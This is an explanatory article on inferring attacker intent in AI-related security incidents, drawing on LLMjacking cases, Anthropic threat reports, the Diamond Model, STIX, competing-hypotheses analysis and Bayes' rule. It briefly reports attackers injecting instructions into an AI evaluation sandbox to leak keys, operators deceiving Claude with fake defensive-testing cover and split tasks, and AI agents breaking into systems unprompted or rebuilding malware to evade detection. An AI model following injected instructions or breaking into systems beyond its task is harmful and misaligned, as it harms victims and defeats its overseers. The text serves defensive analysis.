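# Inferring Attacker Intent from Incident Traces in AI Security Events

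## What investigators are trying to infer

To infer an attacker's intent, investigators use the records an incident leaves behind to try to work out what the attacker meant to achieve. These records, or traces, include log entries, files, conversations and payments. Investigators of computer crime have done this for decades, but AI has widened the range of cases. Some attackers now target AI systems, others use them as tools, and in a few recent intrusions an AI system broke into someone's computers although no person had ordered it to.

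People act on conclusions about an attacker's intent. A firm that takes a break-in for a teenager's experiment will probably just change a password, while one that suspects a foreign intelligence service may rebuild its network. Investigators can rarely determine intent from the traces, partly because "what were they after?" combines several questions.

### Five questions about a stolen key

An invented case helps to distinguish them. A small software firm pays to use a large language model, an AI system that produces text. The firm's programs send an API key, a string of characters, with every request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Someone copies the key, and for a week the firm is charged for requests it never made. When the invoice arrives, the firm cancels the key and the requests stop. As far as anyone can find out, nobody has sold or destroyed anything.

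The firm wants to know what the intruder did, who they were, what result they meant to bring about, why they wanted it, and what they got out of it. Attribution is a judgement about who carried out or ordered an attack. Intent is the result the attacker means to bring about. Motive is the reason for wanting that result, such as money, espionage, protest or curiosity. Payoff is the benefit the attacker gains or expects.

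Investigators may be able to answer any one of these questions without being able to answer the others. The firm might learn from the provider's usage log what happened to the minute, including the number of requests and the network address they came from, but nothing else. Or the police might find the key on a laptop during an unrelated case. The firm then has a name, but if the provider keeps no copies of requests and the suspect won't talk, it still can't say what he used the model for. If the provider did keep the requests, they might turn out to be the chapters of a thriller, sent one at a time for translation into Polish. It would then be fairly clear that the intent was to get the book in Polish, but the firm still wouldn't know whether the person meant to sell it or give it away, or how the key got out.

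An anonymous email reading "that's for firing me" would suggest revenge. But the firm may have let forty people go, so the email might not identify the sender. It also would not show whether the sender wanted to run up a bill or embarrass the firm in front of clients. To judge the payoff, investigators might have only a log of one garbled request, repeated for seven days, with the same useless answer each time. They could be certain that the intruder gained no usable output, but they would not know why the requests were sent, since a broken script and someone with a grudge would leave the same log.

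Thefts like this are common enough to have a name, LLMjacking. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google's Mandiant incident response business and its Threat Intelligence Group have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies on both sides of the Pacific.

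METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, has published an unusually full account of how an attacker stole one of its API keys in March 2026. One of its researchers was running AI agents (AI models that use tools to take many steps toward a goal) on a rented cloud machine, and a flaw in the researcher's app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the machine, asked one of the agents for its API key, and used the key for three weeks. The usage would have been worth about $600,000, but the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so that figure is not METR's cash loss and may not be the attacker's gain.

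METR can describe the act in detail, but it has only a suspicion about intent. It thinks the attacker was probably searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI, to harvest exposed keys. It does not identify the attacker or explain what the three weeks of model use were for.

### Where intent ends and motive begins

Intent and motive mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech, but courts have had to distinguish them. Justice Dickson of the Supreme Court of Canada did so in Lewis v. The Queen (1979), in a passage that appears in Alexi's *The difference between motive and intent*. He described intent as the choice to use certain means to get a certain result, and motive as whatever preceded and prompted that choice.

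A criminal conviction usually requires proof of intent but not of motive. *The Unity of Motive* (Güver, 2024) discusses the English case of Inglis, in which a mother injected her comatose son with a lethal dose of heroin because she believed he was suffering. The court convicted her of murder because she had meant to kill him. Her compassion did not affect the verdict, although motive can count at sentencing.

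Legal writers disagree about what a motive is. Some treat it as a feeling, such as jealousy or greed, that causes the intention. Others treat it as a further intention behind the immediate one, as when a burglar intends to enter a building in order to steal. Güver thinks each view explains only some of the ways people talk about motive, and proposes that motives are a kind of desire, which can both cause an act and make sense of it.

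The view of motive as a further intention is the awkward one for investigators, because it makes the boundary between intent and motive depend on where they stop asking why. The person with the stolen key intends to run the model to translate the book, to translate the book to sell it, and to sell it to pay the rent. In practice, investigators can set the boundary by stating which result is in question and treating the reasons behind it as motive.

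Threat analysts make the same distinction in their records. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2021), a standard format in which organisations exchange information about attackers, has one field for an attacker's goals and another for the motivation behind them. In the standard's own example, the goal is to steal credit card numbers and the motivation is personal gain. An older list, STIX Project's *IntendedEffectVocab 1.0*, covers only intended results, such as extortion, embarrassment and destruction. Both fields in the 2021 format are optional, so analysts can leave the motivation blank when they don't know it. None of the suggested motivations means "unknown". The nearest is "unpredictable", which OASIS reserves for truly random and probably bizarre events and warns analysts not to use as a default.

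In practice, the question of who did it tends to crowd out the others. Intel 471, a threat intelligence company, complains in *The Trouble with Attribution in Cyber Threat Intelligence (Part 1)* (2020) that people often stop asking questions once they have a name. It also counts intent among the clues to identity. That reasoning can become circular if an analyst attributes a break-in to a spy agency because it looks like espionage, then calls it espionage because of the agency.

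Even a name for the attacker may not settle much. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) opens with a wave of attacks on several of the largest banks, for which an Islamist group claimed responsibility. Researchers disagreed about whether to believe the claim, while US senator Joe Lieberman blamed Iran and said economic sanctions were the reason. Each suspected culprit implied a different motive for the same attacks.

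Each question is also harder to answer than the last. Rid and Buchanan (2014) point out in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that forensic evidence can settle how an intruder got in, but that investigators have to form and test hypotheses to say anything about motive. Their model puts "who" and "why" at the top level, which is furthest from the technical evidence and where assumptions and judgement matter most.

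### Why the payoff is often unclear

Intent is easier to infer when the attacker's benefit is visible. If an intruder encrypts a hospital's files and demands a ransom, the motive is clear. Incidents with no visible benefit are harder, and the benefit can be missing for several reasons.

Sometimes an attack fails, or defenders stop it, before the attackers get what they want. In May 2026 attackers probed METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to its staff. METR found no sign that they reached any non-public data. It has an idea of what they wanted only because someone tipped it off. The attackers appeared to be after money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models.

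The gain can also come later, or somewhere the victim cannot see. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research by the security firm Bitsight that found stolen AI keys powering an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. The key's owner sees a bill for model use, while the tool's seller earns money on the forum and the hacking harms other people. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for model credentials. When a thief sells a key to someone else, the thief and the buyer may have separate motives.

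Some attackers gain something other than money. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* describes motives ranging from free personal use to selling access to people banned by an AI service or to entities in sanctioned countries. A sanctioned buyer gains the use of a model it could not lawfully get, and the victim's payment records will not show this. OASIS's list of motives also includes ideology, revenge, notoriety, and personal satisfaction, which covers curiosity and thrill-seeking.

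An attack may be only a test. *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation*, from the cloud security company Wiz, describes attackers who run a script to check whether stolen credentials work and which AI services they give access to. The script sends no queries to the models, and Wiz thinks the attackers do this to avoid detection. An investigator who finds only that check has little evidence of what the attackers intended. They may have been preparing a large fraud, they may have been testing the credentials before selling them, or they may have lost interest after the check.

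Accidents can also look like attacks. If a contractor at the invented firm had left the key in a script and forgotten about it, the result could have been the same week of charges. The OASIS standard lists "accidental" as a motivation, for a well-meaning person who causes harm through distraction or poor training. This seems inconsistent with its definition of a threat actor as an individual, group or organisation that analysts believe to have malicious intent.

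That definition also excludes incidents in which no person chose the target. An AI agent may break into a system on its own initiative while pursuing a goal someone gave it, in which case there may be no human motive for the break-in. Investigators do get a kind of trace that human intruders seldom leave, the chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in text before it acts or answers. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

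A missing payoff also affects whether anyone investigates. Rid and Buchanan observe that organisations assign investigators according to the damage, and that a company may ignore a breach that did no obvious harm, or improve its defences generally without tracing the breach's origins. The incidents whose purpose is hardest to infer may therefore get the least thorough investigations.

### Who has to decide, and what

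Threat analysts at security companies, governments and large firms collect and analyse evidence about attackers to guide defence, work known as cyber threat intelligence. They have to judge whether an intrusion belongs with earlier ones and what the people behind it will do next, and they need findings they can defend to customers and regulators. What an intruder copied or destroyed helps narrow down the suspects, but Zeltser warns in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* that motive can be hard to infer from that alone. He cites a US indictment over a hacking group known as APT41, whose thefts of source code, customer data and business information were consistent with both espionage and profit.

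Fraud teams at banks, payment companies and online shops must decide from transactions, often within seconds, whether to let a payment through, hold it or reverse it. This requires judging whether the customer is honest, because someone who disputes a charge may be the victim of a thief, may have forgotten the purchase, or may be lying.

AI companies use conversations as evidence when deciding whether a model should answer a request and whether to close the account that sent it. Intent can be hard to infer from this evidence. For example, a researcher testing a model's safeguards and a criminal who wants the answer can type the same jailbreak, which is input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should make it refuse.

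Editors of AI incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, usually come to a case late and with the least evidence, often little more than news coverage. They have to decide whether an event belongs in the database and whether to record it as deliberate, accidental or unclear.

### Whether to ask about intent at all

Because there are many ways to misread an attacker's intent, a defender might do better not to infer it. An intent-agnostic response depends only on what the intruder did or what could result. The question is whether such a response is safer than one based on inferred intent.

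Security people have argued for years over a similar question about attribution. TaoSecurity's *Five Reasons Attribution Matters* (2014) replies to technical colleagues who say that attribution doesn't matter. The post concedes that a government can pay to reduce vulnerabilities without knowing who might exploit them. Law enforcement, sanctions and diplomacy, however, need an identified target.

The two incidents at METR differ in how much the response depended on the attacker's intent. In March, METR cut off the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the exposed machine and later added spending alerts, all of which made sense whatever the thief's motive. In May, after a tip-off that someone was targeting it, METR shut down nearly all its public-facing services and closed off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

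## What the evidence shows and what it leaves out

METR's machines would have held no record of what the thief used its stolen key for. The requests went to the model's developer, so only the developer could have kept copies. Evidence about AI-related attacks is often divided among organizations in this way. In Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*, the security firm's head of threat intelligence, David Kasabji, describes what evidence each party may have. A victim may see logins, running programs, network traffic and files. An AI company may see how an account used a model and which tools it called. Cloud firms, security vendors and governments may each hold other evidence.

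### What the victim holds

A victim's records are good for reconstructing what the intruder did. Login records show which accounts the intruder used and when, malware shows what the intruder could do on a machine, and the list of copied files gives some idea of what the intruder thought worth taking.

Intruders also leave files behind. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack in which AI agents got through a company's defences in under ten hours. The responders found structured text files that the agents had used to pass information to one another, and an 80-page audit of the company's security weaknesses that the attacker had told an agent to write. The ransom negotiations made the attacker's purpose clear. Without them, an investigator might have wondered whether the audit came from a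 security tester the company had hired.

Copied files are weaker evidence of intent than they look, because the same files can serve several purposes. In the first half of 2025, a group that Google's analysts call UNC6040 phoned employees, talked them into granting access, and copied their companies' data, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The companies received extortion notes so much later that the analysts track the extortion as a separate cluster, their term for activity that seems to belong together. Until the notes came, a victim could not tell whether the thieves meant to sell the data, publish it or study it.

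The intruder who breaks in may also have no plans for the network, because some groups specialise in gaining access and handing it to another group. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) puts the median time to that hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022, and reports that the first group now installs the second group's tools in advance. The earliest traces look like a minor infection, and they are evidence only of the first group's intent to gain access for someone else.

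Many records are gone before anyone investigates. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, but intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for 393 days on average, so the logs of how they got in had usually expired before anyone noticed the intrusion. Some firewalls keep logs for only a week or a day by default, according to a report by the security company Sophos that Sims summarises. Capable attackers also wipe logs. Mandiant warns that a victim who cannot prove what an intruder copied may have to assume the worst and disclose it, but that assumption is not evidence of what the intruder wanted.

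### What the AI company holds

An attacker who uses an AI model has to give it instructions, and the company that runs the model may keep them. Few other traces contain an attacker's aims in the attacker's own words. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic labels each actor GTG (Generative Threat Group) followed by a number.

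GTG-50020 was a Russian-speaking actor who had broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms and had tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data from one victim. The actor then turned to AI companies. One of them ran an automated sandbox, a contained environment for evaluations, and the actor inserted instructions that caused the sandbox to expose its credentials, including working API keys for several AI providers. The actor switched to the stolen keys and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

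The first company could have seen from its own logs that someone took its keys. It would probably have concluded that the thief wanted free model use or something to sell, and that may have been the reason for taking the keys. But Anthropic reports that the actor's stated goal was access to a Claude model it had not yet released. The actor tried more than a dozen routes to it, and all failed.

The motive is still partly unclear even when the goal is known. Anthropic calls the actor financially motivated, which fits the earlier extortion, but the actor could have wanted an unreleased model either to sell or as a better tool for breaking into hotels.

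Attackers can also lie to a model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, whose operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. They divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

Account and payment records can help identify an attacker, but stolen keys make them point to the wrong person. In spring 2026, GTG-50029, whom Anthropic describes as a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys. The actor wrote a scanner that searched public software containers for exposed keys and tested them, then rotated requests among the working keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Account records for those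 requests would have identified the keys' owners, who were ordinary customers.

Anthropic could nevertheless see what the actor was building. The campaign had 42 targets, including political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and the actor got into at least 14 of them. The actor built a search engine called "fafsearch", which combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from older data breaches. Visitors to a hidden website could use it to search by name for people linked to a political movement. The purpose is unusually clear for this field, although Anthropic does not name the actor.

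A provider's records cover only its own models. In *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, Paquette (2026) investigated what appears to be the same campaign and found that the hacker had used at least one other AI, a Chinese one. Paquette leaves open whether this was one hacker or a team.

In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. The agency presumably did this for the fees. Anthropic found signs that one or more clients had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but could not confirm who had commissioned the articles, so the clients' reasons remain a guess.

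### What outsiders can add

Attackers sometimes give direct evidence of what they want, such as a ransom note. In 14% of the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and in 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attacker.

An extortion message is weaker evidence of who sent it than of what the sender wants. In September 2025, someone claiming to belong to the CL0P extortion brand emailed companies to say they had stolen documents from the companies' Oracle business software. Google's analysts linked the activity to a known group, FIN11. According to Mandiant, they relied on several similarities with FIN11's past campaigns, and the use of CL0P's leak site was only one of them.

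Negotiators can also learn things that are missing from the logs. In Unit 42's case, the attacker told negotiators about using frontier AI models and purpose-built attack software. Someone demanding a ransom has reason to exaggerate their capabilities, but the responders had other reasons to believe the claim, including the files the agents left behind.

An attacker's choice of victims and of what to publish about them can point to a motive. GTG-50029 put stolen files on a leak site on Tor, a network that hides a website's location. Anthropic described the targets only as European political parties and connected organisations. Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) identified them as French far-right organisations. The likely motive is therefore opposition to the far right, although a rival party on the right could also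 have used the membership lists.

Outside researchers may start an investigation. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner helped Anthropic find an account producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, and the project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved.

Court records come late, usually only after the authorities have a suspect. They can contain messages, bank records and testimony that neither a victim nor an AI company could obtain alone, but they can still leave the motive unresolved, as the APT41 indictment did.

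### Interrupted attacks and attackers nobody caught

All of these records contain less evidence of intent when an attack stops early, because the last step often reveals the purpose. In 2025 Google's analysts tracked at least ten clusters that had probably exploited the same flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software. In the break-ins that Mandiant describes, the intruders stopped after establishing a foothold and doing reconnaissance. Several of the clusters were suspected Chinese espionage groups, but an extortionist would have begun the same way.

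AI companies ban accounts when they detect misuse, which leaves gaps in the evidence. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, had to allow for these gaps when they scored banned Claude accounts for risk. The traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Someone who used Claude to write working malware would score zero if nobody had seen them deploy it. So would a beginner who produced a dangerous program by accident, with no intent to harm. The Anthropic team instead added the components of its score, so both cases still registered as risks, but the score no longer predicts whether an attack will succeed.

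The study covers 832 accounts, which the team chose because it had enough detail about their activities to classify them. Accounts that left a short or ambiguous trail are therefore less likely to be included, and attackers Anthropic never noticed are missing. The September 2026 case studies are even more selective because Anthropic picked the most notable and novel activity it had found.

Selection also distorts figures on motive. Mandiant classed 41% of the clusters it observed in 2025 as financially motivated and 16% as espionage, which leaves 43% in neither group. These figures make poor starting odds for the motive behind an unexplained break-in. Spies try to stay hidden, and espionage intrusions went undiscovered for a median of 122 days, against 14 days for all intrusions, so the 2025 count will have missed some of that year's spying, though nobody knows how much. Extortionists announce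 themselves, so an unexplained break-in, where no ransom note has arrived, is already unlike many of the cases in the 41%.

### Why skill is a weaker sign of state backing

Investigators used to fill some of these gaps by looking at how skilled the attacker was. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, for decades they took sophisticated operations as a sign of state backing and crude ones as the work of amateurs or petty criminals. State backing suggested espionage or sabotage. Anthropic now argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation.

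Suppose, for illustration, that states carry out 10% of intrusions, and that 80% of state intrusions look sophisticated but only 5% of the others do. Out of 1,000 intrusions, 80 of the 100 by states and 45 of the 900 by others would look sophisticated, so a sophisticated-looking intrusion would have a 64% chance of being a state's work. If every attacker then had AI agents, and 60% of the non-state intrusions looked sophisticated as a result, that would be 540 intrusions, alongside the same 80 by states. The chance would fall to about 13%, barely above the investigator's starting estimate of 10%.

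Anthropic's evidence for the change is a set of individual cases. GTG-50029, apparently working alone, exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress to get into at least four sites. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Two of the operators in GTG-10007, an espionage operation, were undergraduates. These cases show that small groups can now do work that used to require a skilled team, but not how common this is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. If the true figure were 15% instead of the invented 60%, there would still be a 37% chance that a state was behind a sophisticated intrusion.

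Across 832 accounts, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score, so sophistication explained about 8% of the variation. Skill was therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an account was. The study did not test whether skilled attackers were more likely to work for a state.

Other habits that used to identify attackers may become less useful too. Conscia's Kasabji argues that two unrelated attackers who use the same AI agent against similar networks could leave very similar traces, because the software made the choices, and that one attacker's traces could differ from victim to victim. He expects analysts to rely more on timing, political context, targets and the kinds of information an attacker keeps going after.

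GTG-20006 used AI agents that rebuilt their malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic links the group to Russian state espionage, partly because its targets included Ukrainian officials and drone makers. But those targets are also the main evidence of what the group wanted, so the reasoning can become circular. Anthropic concludes that state and criminal groups now differ mainly in intent. That makes investigators' work harder, because skill was one of the clues they used to infer intent.

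### Whether anyone else can check

The argument over GTG-1002 was largely about whether outsiders could verify an AI company's account of an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that this group, which it described as Chinese and state-sponsored, had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical details, such as network addresses, that let other defenders search for the same attacker. It also did not explain how Anthropic had concluded that the group worked for China.

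Security researchers objected to the report almost at once. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, complained that it gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information. A commentary in SC Media pointed out that no government intelligence agency had yet publicly backed the attribution, but added that this did not make it wrong.

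Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it has agreements with. He also gave some of the reasons for suspecting China, but said he could not disclose everything. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched what he took to be the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday.

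Working during office hours suggests that the attackers were employees, but the pattern fits a private contractor as well as a ministry, and an attacker who wanted to look Chinese could easily copy it. The overlaps with earlier groups are probably stronger evidence, but outsiders could not examine them.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model for the campaign when they had private ones, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Publishing the attackers' network addresses would have let other companies check whether the same group had targeted them, and perhaps helped link it to a known group, but would not have shown whether the aim was to be noticed or ordinary espionage.

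In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic added that GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, and used 30 techniques from ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases, such as attackers' network addresses, web domains and Telegram group IDs. Microsoft had also described in July how GTG-20006 infected guests through hotel wifi. Defenders can compare these details with their own logs, but they have no similar way to check what GTG-50020 wanted. Anthropic paraphrases the actor's goal without quoting the actor, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account.

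## How threat analysts test explanations of motive

Analysts rarely have evidence of motive as direct as GTG-50020's stated goal. They usually have traces that fit several motives, and they have to decide which one best explains the traces. Many of their methods come from government intelligence agencies. These methods help analysts lay out the evidence and let colleagues check the reasoning, but in experiments the best-known one has not made people's judgements more accurate.

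### Where intent enters the Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes each step of an intrusion by four features. The adversary is whoever carries out the step, and the capability is the tool or technique they use. The infrastructure is the addresses, accounts and machines they work through, and the victim is the target. For the invented firm whose API key someone copied, the victim is the firm, the infrastructure includes the network address in the provider's usage log, and the adversary and capability are blank.

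Analysts can use the lines between the features to decide where to look next. A company might find malware on its network, find a web domain inside the malware, trace the domain to a network address, and then search its firewall logs for other machines that contacted that address. The address's registration details might lead to the adversary, but often they don't. The model's designers expect the adversary feature to be empty for most events, at least at first.

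In the Diamond Model, intent belongs to the "social-political" link between attacker and victim. The model treats the attacker as a consumer who needs something, such as income, status among hackers or political power, and the victim as a producer who unwittingly supplies it. That need and the victim's ability to meet it define the attacker's intent. Caltagirone and colleagues consider intent critical, but they treat it as a detail of the social-political link, from which analysts can form hypotheses about the attacker's wider needs, rather than as one of the model's main features.

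One victim can usually meet several of an attacker's needs. Anthropic points out that a stolen AI key gives a thief something to sell, free computing power, and cover.

A list of victims is more informative. GTG-20006, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage, broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels. Its other victims included Ukrainian officials and drone makers, which suggests that the attackers wanted the wifi to reach particular guests. An investigator who saw only the break-in at one wifi company might reasonably have suspected card theft. In the Diamond Model's terms, the wifi companies were first victims and then infrastructure for the next step of the attack.

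A list of victims is reliable evidence of motive only if the analyst has grouped the intrusions correctly. Two unrelated attackers may rent servers from the same host or use the same public tool, and an analyst may put them in one group. Every wrongly included victim changes the group's apparent purpose. The error grows as analysts use the group to classify later intrusions.

Persistence can also be a clue to motive. If an attacker loses access and works hard to regain it, that victim probably had something the attacker particularly wanted. An attacker who moves on may have needed any vulnerable machine. Caltagirone and colleagues recount an early case, known as "Berferd", in which the intruders resisted technical countermeasures and public shaming, and finally stopped after someone phoned their mothers. Persistence is better evidence of how much an attacker wanted access than of why.

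The model also separates the operator, who does the hacking, from the customer, who benefits from it. When these are different people, "the attacker's motive" can have two correct answers.

### The motives analysts can record

Analysts need a list of possible motives before they can test them, and the STIX 2.1 standard suggests ten: accidental, coercion, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organisational gain, personal gain, personal satisfaction, revenge and unpredictable. Coercion means that someone is forcing the attacker to act. Dominance means wanting to force the target into submission or irrelevance. Organisational gain includes gaining an advantage over a competitor, including a rival military.

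The list of ten motives leaves out espionage and sabotage because they are actions, not reasons for acting. A government that steals drone designs might want organisational gain, dominance or both, so two analysts can agree that an intrusion was espionage and still record different motives. Analysts can also add their own terms, since the ten are only suggestions.

The standard has separate fields for an attacker's primary motivation, any secondary ones, and the personal motivations of the individuals involved. The last field is useful when an individual's motive differs from the organization's, as when an employee of a spy agency mainly wants a salary.

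### Comparing explanations side by side

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, worried that his colleagues settled on an explanation early and then gave too much weight to evidence that fitted it, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. Most evidence fits more than one explanation, so it is easy to find support for a favourite. A chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) sets out his remedy, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts test all the explanations at once and look for evidence against each.

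Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, set out his eight steps:

1. List every plausible explanation. More than seven becomes impractical.
2. List the evidence, including things that one would expect to find but that are missing.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and score how well each item fits each explanation.
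4. Remove items that fit all the explanations, since they can't help to choose between them.
5. Prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it.
6. Check how far that result depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the losers.
8. Say what future discovery would show that the conclusion was mistaken.

In the version that *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes, the fifth step is unusual because the analyst adds up only the negative scores. Scores run from −2 for highly inconsistent evidence to +2 for highly consistent evidence. An explanation with four items strongly in its favour and one strongly against it gets −2, so it loses to an explanation with almost no support and one item mildly against it, which gets −1.

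GTG-10007 is a good case on which to test explanations of motive, because Anthropic calls it an espionage operation but some details suggest otherwise. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province, and targeted about fifty organisations. Thirteen AI agents ran on a schedule to collect public material, including US military and government web pages. Another program summarised and scored this material in the style of an intelligence report. The group also scanned government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia.

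Two of the operators, however, were undergraduates studying computing. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive security, which means attacking computer systems. The scanning was global, but Anthropic reports that the operators focused their hands-on efforts "exclusively" on victims in China.

At least three explanations are plausible. The operators may have been gathering intelligence for the Chinese state, building skills and a portfolio to get jobs, or collecting exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and data to sell. The evidence in the table below comes from Anthropic's account, but the scores are invented for illustration, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

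| Evidence | Intelligence for the state | Skills and a job | Exploits or data to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators were students, one seeking an offensive-security job | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Reconnaissance of foreign government networks | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduled collection of public military material | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Hands-on intrusions only in China | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Theft of citizen records from a Southeast Asian agency | +2 | −1 | +1 |
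| Theft of student data from an education company | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| No sale or ransom demand in Anthropic's account | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Discovery of new flaws in security products | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Sum of negative scores** | **−2** | **−2** | **−3** |

In Heuer's fourth step, the analyst removes the row for the new security flaws, because a spy, a job applicant and an exploit seller would all want them. The row is removed even though the flaws are the most technically impressive item, with one automated workflow producing more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

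Espionage and job-seeking then tie, but espionage would win if one doubtful score, the −2 for intrusions in China, were −1. That score assumes that a Chinese intelligence service would want foreign victims. The service might also want information about companies and people at home, or the operators might have been practising before they attacked anyone abroad.

Anthropic reports that the group retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency, which is hard to reconcile with hands-on work only in China. Perhaps the AI agents fetched the records without much human direction. An analyst who thought so might decide that the theft revealed little about the operators' own aims and change the −1 under job-seeking to 0, which would give job-seeking the best score.

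Another problem is that ACH is designed for cases in which exactly one explanation is true. The students could have been collecting intelligence for a contractor because they wanted the contractor to hire them. The customer's motive would then be espionage, while the students' would be to get a job. Anthropic names no customer. Its espionage label fits the collection platform well, since few job applicants would need one, but it explains less convincingly what the students wanted. Evidence that a customer requested particular documents would strengthen the case for espionage. Evidence that the students showed their exploits to QiAnXin's interviewers would support the career explanation without ruling out espionage.

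### Grading the sources

Each row of such a table also depends on whether the evidence is true. Intelligence agencies commonly grade reports with the Admiralty code. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reproduces the code in full. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number rates the piece of information from 1 (most credible) to 5 (least credible). C means the source is fairly reliable, and 3 means the claim is possibly true. F and 6 mean the analyst has no basis for a judgement.

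The two grades can differ, because a good source can pass on a bad rumour. If someone opens a new Telegram account and says the attack was a protest, an analyst might grade the message F3. In unpublished research that Karvetski and Mandel cite, 82 intelligence experts gave F3 claims an average 53% chance of being accurate, compared with 61% for C3 claims and 93% for A1 claims. An F3 message about motive should therefore hardly change an analyst's mind.

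Even when a firewall log accurately records an attacker's Russian-language file names, the attacker may have chosen those names as a false flag.

Analysts can also count the same fact twice. An analyst could enter GTG-1002's nine-to-six days and free weekends in separate rows of an ACH table, although both mostly indicate that the attackers kept office hours. Karvetski and Mandel report an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. The tendency was stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

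### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Heuer's scoring takes no account of how common each kind of attack is. Bayes' rule does. It starts from the probability of each explanation before the evidence, the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if that explanation were true. Dividing by the total for all the explanations gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence:

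P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose a company discovers that an intruder has logged in with stolen credentials. After several weeks, it has received no ransom note and found no sign that the intruder took data. The analyst considers four explanations: extortion, espionage, preparation for sabotage, and testing of credentials or tools.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
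|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 29% |
| Espionage | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 29% |
| Preparation for sabotage | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 12% |
| Testing | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.060 | 29% |

The likelihoods don't have to add up to 1, because each is estimated under a different assumed motive. The likelihood for extortion is low because an extortionist would normally have stolen something or demanded money by then. The products in the fourth column add up to 0.205, and 0.060 divided by 0.205 is about 29%.

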